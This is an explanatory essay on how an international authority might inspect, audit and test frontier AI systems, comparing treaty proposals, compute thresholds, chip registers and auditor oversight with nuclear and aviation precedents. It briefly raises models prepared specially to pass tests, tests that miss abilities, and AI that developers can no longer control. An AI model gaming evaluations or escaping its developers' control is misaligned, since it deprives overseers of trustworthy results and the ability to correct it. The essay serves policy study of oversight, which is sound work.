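# Inspecting, auditing and testing AI systems under an international authority: the powers needed and what verification can show

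## What an international AI inspector would do, and what exists now

An international AI inspectorate would be a body, created by agreement among states, with a legal right to examine the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. None exists. An early version of the idea appears in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published on 22 May 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist, wrote it.

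They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental work. They thought AI could conceivably surpass experts in most domains within ten years, and they wanted "something like an IAEA" to oversee projects working toward superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material from peaceful use to weapons. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a set threshold, such as a level of capability or an amount of computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also limit how widely a company released a model and set the level of security around it.

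Altman and his co-authors wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and to leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would then make them law. Altman and his co-authors had some hope that tracking computing power and energy use could make the plan workable. Yet in the same statement they argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and even that might fail. They did not address the related problem with their own proposal, that an agency unable to find hidden projects would inspect only those willing to be inspected.

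### The powers and the terms

Suppose a company tells the agency it runs 100,000 AI chips at one site. To inspect the site, officials would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the company's register, and copy the logs of what the chips did last month. For an audit, the agency would order the company to open its files to an outside firm. The auditors might read unpublished test results, interview the engineers who produced them, and report whether the company delayed a release when its own policy called for it. To test for compliance, the agency would give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a replica of a bank's network, and compare its score with the limit in the standard.

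Inspections, audits and evaluations are different activities, though the terms are often used interchangeably. In an inspection, officials use a legal right to visit or examine a site, its equipment or its records. An audit is an independent assessment of a developer's systems, practices and claims against a standard, using non-public information. The auditor need not be an official and may have only a contract with the company. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and a developer can run one by itself.

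Inspections, audits and evaluations can all serve verification, which means establishing whether a party's claim about its AI systems is true or whether it has complied with a rule. An evaluation alone is seldom enough. If a model refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a biological weapon, the testers have learned something about the copy they tested, but they have not verified that customers get the same copy or that the company didn't prepare this one for the test.

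### What there is to inspect

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Making one starts with specialised chips, often called GPUs, that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Because these chips are expensive manufactured goods, they have serial numbers, sales records and shipping papers, which an inspector could examine before the chips are used.

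Companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, where fast cables join them so they can work on one job. A large data centre is hard to disguise because it needs a great deal of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. An inspector on site could count the chips and check how the cables connect them and how much power they draw.

In the next stage, training, software feeds the model a vast quantity of text and other data. The model predicts what comes next, and the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the next prediction. After a great many repetitions, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding good answers and successful work on tasks. Training leaves code, data, logs and saved intermediate copies of the model, most of which developers guard closely.

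The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of a thousand trillion (10^15) operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Running at full capacity, the same chips could have performed at most about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long it has had them can therefore set an upper limit on the training it could have done, without reading the company's code. This is a large part of why the 2023 statement focused on tracking computing power.

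The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model, so an inspector might want to examine the locks, passwords and staff permissions around it. Access to the weights also affects how deep a test can go. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while white-box access also allows the tester to examine or modify the weights and the model's internal activity.

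To deploy a model, the company loads copies of its weights onto many chips, which run a new calculation for each question from a user. Developers also use new models internally, sometimes long before the public can, and an inspector who looked only at released products would miss this earlier use. Deployment also produces usage logs and incident reports, which an inspector could examine along with the filters that block dangerous requests.

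The same chips can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next, which complicates all these stages. A visitor walking between the racks cannot see which job, or workload, the chips are running.

### Declared, undeclared, and safe

An inspector therefore has two separate jobs. One is to check declared activity. If a company reports 100,000 chips at a site and says they spent the summer serving users, the inspector has to find out whether that is true. The other is to find activity that nobody has reported, such as a second data centre or a consignment of chips that never reached its official buyer. An inspector checking a declaration has a known address and an operator who has agreed, at least on paper, to cooperate, but an inspector searching for hidden chips has neither. Even perfect results at every declared site would not show whether undeclared sites exist. Arguments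 about whether AI is "verifiable" are often confused because one side is thinking of registered data centres and the other of secret ones.

Verifying that a developer followed a rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer. A treaty might require every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to pass a fixed set of tests before release, and inspectors might confirm full compliance in every signatory state. The models could still be dangerous if the tests missed an ability or a developer altered a model after it passed. Better training methods might also produce the same ability with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold for testing. It is also possible for a standard to be sound but impossible for outsiders to check.

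### Where things stood in early December 2026

No worldwide body holds any of the powers in the 2023 statement. The most prominent recent call for a step in that direction came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, whose term ends at the end of December. On 23 November, at the close of a special AI safety summit hosted by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, he called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country put these into practice. He asked states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral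 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

"Independent evaluation and oversight" is the item on the list closest to an inspectorate, but it is still far from one because the list assigns the work to no agency and includes no right of entry. Much of the summit dealt with a different concern, that most countries have little say over AI and little capacity to examine it. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. The summit's formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to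 invest in AI capacity in the Global South.

The next day Guterres took the argument to the Security Council, where he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", and a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held the makers to account. His phrase about verifying risks combines the two things that the treaty example above separates. An inspector can verify a chip count or a test procedure, but whether a model is dangerous is a scientific judgement that a legal right to enter a building doesn't settle.

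Any such framework would depend heavily on the United States and China. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The Chinese side confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House, which calls the technology "super intelligence", did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the US rejects "a globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026).

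The dialogue has since become slightly more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November, after returning from a meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Exchanging testing methods could well help a future inspector, who would need methods that both governments trust. But it gives neither state any right to test the other's models, and Bessent's account of the military understanding included no way to check it. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged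 safety coordination between the two countries, while President Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Smaller groups have gone further in written declarations. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open, and a day later the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, as Japan's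 Sakana AI was missing. By the Bridgetown summit Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. As of 10 November the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

The signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, and to supporting evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves room for a developer to decide that outside evaluation is not appropriate. Oversight stays with national authorities, and nothing in the Paris Call lets anyone inspect a company without its consent. On incidents, the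 signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Dutch and Élysée texts include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text of the same sentence does not. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, which is fair if it is compared with the 2023 proposal.

Some executives with ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX want the industry to develop AI more slowly, while the chiefs of Meta and Nvidia want it to go as fast as possible, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A slowdown would make the inspector's work much more important, since a company that holds back will want proof that its rivals are holding back too. So far the industry's written commitments, including an accord executives signed at the White House in September, rely mainly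 on self-regulation.

There are four main views on what should fill the gap. Some want states to create an international inspectorate with binding powers over the largest AI projects, much as OpenAI's leaders described in 2023. Others would leave inspection to national regulators and licensed auditors, and have an international body certify that they do it properly. A third group would put money and engineers into verification tools before anyone drafts a treaty that depends on them. A fourth, which includes the current US administration, rejects an international inspectorate altogether.

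## The case for an international inspectorate with binding powers

An AI model that helps someone design a pathogen, or one that its developers can no longer control, could kill people in other countries whose governments had no say in its training. Those governments can't regulate a foreign company, and a government that regulates its own companies strictly may let a rival take the lead.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give rough estimates relevant to that last worry in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and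 China paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. These are guesses based on how the leading models compared in 2025, but they show why a pause by one or even two countries looks inadequate to people who fear the technology itself.

Verification matters because a state that is willing to hold back still has to believe that others are doing the same. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that weak checking both lets cheats escape and gives honest states a reason to cheat first. As an invented example, suppose two states each score 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds.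 Two governments that sincerely prefer restraint will therefore race if each is only 60 per cent sure of the other, and an inspector whose reports raise that to 80 per cent can change the outcome without punishing anybody.

Suppose racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then the better choice at any level of trust, and inspection helps only if racing is penalized when detected. This is the main reason to give an inspectorate binding powers and not just a right to inspect.

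Company assurances do little to raise p. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that developers know their own models best but have a conflict of interest when they design tests that might expose a risk in their own product. A foreign government has another reason to doubt these assurances, because the company may be working with its home government.

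How much power an inspectorate needs depends on what it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that AI has around a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and argue that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. They want a halt that could last decades, whereas Scholefield and colleagues would let development continue until auditors find an unacceptable risk. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) raises more ordinary fears, that models will help people make cyber or biological weapons and that countries with loose rules will undercut the rest. He wants an agency that both promotes and polices frontier AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy as well as policing it.

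### What would trigger oversight

All three proposals start from the amount of computing used in training, because officials can estimate it before the model exists, while nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Models that existed when the agreement took effect could receive at most another 10^23 FLOP of training.

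These limits are low. A 100-day run on 100,000 chips would use about 350 times the compute at which the ban starts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below existing models to leave a margin for better training methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

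They add a second trigger based on hardware. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The number follows from the training limits. Running at half speed with low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second:

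10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 62,500,000 seconds, or about two years

Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could reach the monitored range in a week, but would have to run it without interruption for two years to reach the ban threshold.

Belfield sets his trigger at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher than the MIRI ceiling. He wrote that no run had yet been that large, and he expected the threshold to rise over time so that it would only ever affect a few companies. The 10^26 figure was also the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models. The institutes could revise the threshold and add other measures to it. Thresholds in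 the treaty proposals they reviewed ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

The disagreement is therefore substantial. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would be a serious violation of the MIRI agreement, but Belfield's agency would give it no special scrutiny.

### What states would declare, and who would check

Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and give a register of the chips to a new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

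A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to show officials all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and the run could not start until both had agreed in writing. Scher and colleagues also want continuous checks on how declared chips are used, through resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements or repeat runs of declared work. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both. This looks more like two rival inspectorates with a shared secretariat than like the IAEA. It is probably realistic, since neither government is likely to rely on an international official's word for its security.

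Most inspectors under the conditional treaty would be national. Scholefield and colleagues propose that the safety institutes or other public bodies test models during development, with access to at least some of their inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each used, and chip buyers and sellers would report their transactions. An international institution might carry out site inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but Scholefield and colleagues say only that this "may be beneficial".

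They also acknowledge that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its results. If an American institute cleared an American model, officials in Beijing would be trusting the US government instead of the company. That would be an improvement, but it may not be enough.

Belfield also begins with national regulators. Companies would tell their own government about planned frontier runs, large data centres, large foreign cloud jobs, security measures and test results. His International AI Agency would turn national practices into common standards, then check whether companies and states followed them. At first it might only compare what companies had published with what independent testers had found. Remote monitoring would come later, and inspectors would visit the largest data centres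 only after that, perhaps to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. He thinks this could take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before it had a model agreement on inspections.

### Who could order a stop

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the technical body could pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. In an emergency, its director could immediately tighten the thresholds for up to thirty days. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because a limit on computing alone would become less effective as methods improved.

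An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would sit above the technical body. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also have to approve every challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) by consensus. The host state would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness. The council has two members, China and the United States, and either could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The inspections would therefore work best against states without a seat. Against the two countries that matter most, the draft relies on spies, satellites, whistleblowers and the threat of "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could take these without the council's prior consent. They would normally begin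 with sanctions and could extend to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues say they spell this out because deterrence works better when everyone understands it. But the hardest question is whether a superpower is cheating, and under this arrangement another superpower would make the final judgment instead of the inspectorate.

Under the conditional treaty, a safety institute would have to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If it found otherwise, the state would have to make the company pause. A government that wanted the model badly enough could ignore its institute, and Scholefield and colleagues specify no penalty for that.

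In Belfield's scheme, national regulators would decide whether a training run could begin and whether a company could release the resulting model. The international agency's leverage would come from a companion treaty, which he calls the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to sell advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Unlike an air strike, this penalty would be automatic. It could work because a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps of chip production, and because chips go out of date too quickly to be worth hoarding.

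However, Belfield expects China to stay outside because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. His agency could stop allies from undercutting one another, but it would give neither the United States nor China proof that the other was holding back. Providing that proof was the original reason for an inspectorate. Scher and colleagues make China a central party to their proposed agreement, but admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

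### The nuclear comparison

All these authors borrow from nuclear arms control. Baker made the most detailed study of whether they should, mostly while working as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

Under the IAEA's standard agreements, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts with measurements, cameras and seals. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these agreements. But governments had not designed the agreements to find secret facilities, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built some that the safeguards did not expose. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to ones it had declared, and outsiders learned how far the programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. Dozens of states then agreed to Additional Protocols, which give inspectors wider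 access.

Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger nuclear safeguards system. That is encouraging but not strong evidence that the system works, because it has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a suspected weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA did detect undeclared activity there. For 2021, the agency reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

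Inspecting AI chips poses many of the same problems as inspecting nuclear material. Reactors and data centres both have legitimate uses, so banning them is unattractive and inspectors have to monitor how their owners use them. Both contain commercial and military secrets, both belong to a mixture of companies and governments, and a state might put great effort into deceiving inspectors about either. Inspectors can count chips as they count nuclear material, with the advantage that far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can supply uranium or the equipment to process it.

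Other features of nuclear inspection do not carry over to AI. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can pick up in samples, but training a model leaves nothing comparable. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a computer was doing. In 2023 Baker thought it unclear whether anyone could verify that without exposing valuable secrets. His optimism depended on preparing secure, affordable ways to check the hardware and a limited inspection system that states could expand when they had the political will.

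Belfield recommends starting small because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one, often after an embarrassment. That history supports his gradual approach, but it fits poorly with Scher and colleagues' view that the world must avoid even one failure. The nuclear regime survived Iraq's deception and improved as a result. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, there would be no chance to learn from such a mistake, so an inspectorate would have to be good from the start.

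### What inspections would cost

Baker concluded from a rough calculation that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than, or very roughly similar to, what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. He counted both the inspectors' budget and the disruption to the sites.

The estimate covers only large-scale AI development in data centres. It assumes that nobody can get round the rules with ordinary consumer chips. It also assumes that AI chips have built-in mechanisms, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, so inspectors mainly have to confirm that these are present and intact. It excludes the cost of developing and making the mechanisms, and any computing speed lost to them. Baker thought research could bring the total down to an acceptable level, but he did not show that it had.

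The growth of data centres since 2023 affects this estimate less than one might expect, at least for visits to large sites, because inspectors can check a random sample of chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered or missing chip, they need to examine roughly 3N/k chips, where N is the number on the register and k is the number altered or missing. At a site with 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are missing, that is about 300. If the site grows to a million chips, the sample is still about 300 if 10,000 are missing, but rises to about 3,000 if inspectors still need to detect the loss of 1,000.

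Whether growth upsets the estimate therefore depends on how large a loss of chips inspectors can tolerate. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, in which case the work grows with the industry. Belfield's threshold rises with the frontier, so his inspectors could tolerate larger losses as sites grew. On either view, more sites would require more travel and staff.

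Even so, the inspectors' budget is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Baker estimates that the organisation monitoring nuclear tests with a worldwide sensor network spends about $100 million a year on verification. Ten years at that rate would cost $1 billion, while Belfield expected the largest training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030.

Two of Baker's assumptions look weaker than his arithmetic. The MIRI agreement covers any cluster above 16 H100s, not just large data centres, and may keep inspectors on site permanently, so his estimate is a poor guide to what it would cost. The chip mechanisms are also not ready. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on them and thought two to five more years of development was the most relevant estimate. Until the mechanisms exist, an inspectorate would have to rely on people and cameras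 instead, or have the chips switched off.

### Uranium does not copy itself

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that uranium is a physical substance and AI is software. If a state takes uranium from a declared plant, the accounts show a shortage, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible, and that making one takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. He estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. That would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He argues that the training run is the proper equivalent of enriching uranium, and that inspectors can monitor it.

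This answer shows that an inspectorate could control the creation of new frontier models, provided that large-scale training remains necessary. The computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. The answer doesn't show that an inspectorate could control a model once it exists, as Scher and colleagues largely concede. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above their own ceiling by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone could download. They see no feasible way to stop people using those models, so their draft only restricts further training.

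Scher and colleagues could accept that gap because, in August 2025, it was not clear that using existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have advanced a lot since then, so that assumption is much less safe. If an existing model can do dangerous work, inspectors have to monitor what people use chips for as well as what they train on them. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring use to be harder and more intrusive.

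The objection also means that inspectors would have to check computer security. A state could declare every chip, pass every test and still have a model stolen. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but keeping out a capable foreign state takes the fourth or fifth. An inspectorate could require such protection before a training run began, but it could not undo the theft of a model's weights.

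## The case for certifying national regulators and licensing auditors

An inspector who can read a developer's training code and examine its models learns much of what a foreign spy would want to know. Some researchers would therefore keep international officials out of AI companies. Under their proposal, the international body would examine governments, and each government would examine the companies on its territory, using its own staff or auditors it had licensed.

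*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed plan of this kind. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than individual companies or projects. IAIO staff would normally monitor a company only if its government asked them to. Two co-authors worked at Microsoft, which the scheme would regulate. Belfield's agency would also begin with national regulators, but its inspectors would eventually visit the largest data centres.

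### From a minimum standard to a trade ban

States would first agree on a minimum standard for regulating frontier AI. In Trager and colleagues' example, the standard would require licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. A company planning a large run would tell its regulator beforehand what data, training method and hardware it meant to use, and the company or an outside assessor would evaluate the risks. Data-centre operators would account for the chips they bought and refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

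The IAIO would then check whether each state had put the standard into law and whether its regulator could enforce it, and would certify the states that passed. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

In the stronger version of the plan, a state has to enact these bans to keep its certificate. Punishing a state that cheats usually takes political effort that each government would rather leave to others. Under this rule the punishment is automatic, and governments would need to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to have their intended effects. They admit that if one or two large markets left, others might follow until at most the weaker version survived.

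They expect the bans to survive a challenge under world trade law, as long as the bans reduce the risk and no milder measure is reasonably available. The practical difficulty seems greater to me than the legal one.

Customs officers can turn back a machine, but they could not tell from a finished pump whether an engineering firm had designed it using an uncertified model over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The chip ban would be easier to apply because chips are physical goods.

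Many states could not afford a regulator with the necessary skills, so the IAIO would offer to monitor companies for them, while the home state kept the power to punish. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to the firm that checks a lift. He said a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift would be less convincing. The comparison supports outside monitoring for small states, but it applies equally to the United States and China, which would inspect their own companies under this plan.

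### Aircraft, ships and dirty money

The plan borrows from three bodies that review states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees civil aviation. Its auditors examine the state's aviation laws and operating rules, how it issues licences, and how it resolves safety problems. They can demand information and declare a "Significant Safety Concern" if they doubt that the state can oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation. ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance and helps states that fall short. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

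ICAO's weakness is that it cannot ground planes. That power belongs to national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which assesses foreign governments itself and can bar their airlines. The threat works because airlines want to fly to the United States. A similar ban would do much less harm to an AI developer that sells mostly at home or works mostly for its own government.

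Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, and the authors attribute much of the direct effect on safety to national regulators, airlines and airports. Crashes are also hard to hide, so poor oversight eventually shows.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does a similar job for shipping. It audits states and has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that fails its audit.

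The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, looks more closely at whether rules work. Its reviewers compare a country's laws with 40 recommendations, then judge whether the authorities achieve 11 practical results. FATF puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list. It reported that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Yet nobody can measure money laundering well enough to say how much the rules have prevented. An AI organisation would face the same problem, since it could count new laws and licences but would struggle to show that they had averted a rare disaster.

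### Government inspectors or private auditors

Certification leaves each state to decide who examines its companies. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for guidance in nine existing audit regimes, eight American and one European. The regimes covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

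They suggest that a government first assess how critical an audit is. An audit is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risks are poorly understood, checking a company's claims is expensive, or the auditor will see sensitive information. The more critical it is, the stronger the case for a public body or a government-appointed auditor. The government should then ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them efficiently. If there are many audits to do and they reveal few secrets, private firms may be the better choice. Finally, the government should match the auditor to the job, which may mean having one organisation design the audit and another collect or judge the evidence.

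The nine cases broadly fit this pattern. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in AI tests that concern national security or need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could audit management and most security practices and run standard black-box tests.

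The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. Its scores depend on rough proxies, such as the length of technical standards and the number of news search results. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the industry and audit conditions, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 and company accounts 1.43. Advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it proves and how the industry develops. The framework therefore gives little help to a government that has not already decided how large the risk is.

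Staffing estimates are just as uncertain. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of public auditors in other industries to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) estimated that non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred specialised safety testers in total. Licensing many national regulators at once would leave each with very few of these people.

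### When the audited company pays

Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. Even if a contract guarantees the fee whatever the result, the auditor may want to be hired again. AI auditors also need the company's permission to see its next model, so even an unpaid auditor has a reason to be tactful. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they know the problem first-hand but would also benefit from more auditing.

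The proposed remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest come mostly from accountancy. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, and staff would wait before moving between auditor and developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Each audit would also state its AI Assurance Level, a measure of how much confidence it gives.

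Another rule, that no client should provide too much of an auditor's income, is hard to apply to frontier AI. Other professions often limit each client's share to 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. Even if all clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to stay within 15 per cent and ten to stay within 10 per cent. There are few frontier developers, and several auditors would be competing for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could also serve smaller AI companies.

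Changing who pays would deal with the conflict more directly. Insurers could hire the auditors, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could pay from a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and did not choose between them, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

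They do recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members so that no single country controlled it. It would complement the IAIO, which would check states. But the new body would have little to inspect in China at present. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which outsiders had tested a Chinese model before its release, and both Chinese and American law can restrict a foreign auditor's access.

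### What the national institutes do together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to a working group of national AI examiners. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK has coordinated the network since the renaming, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

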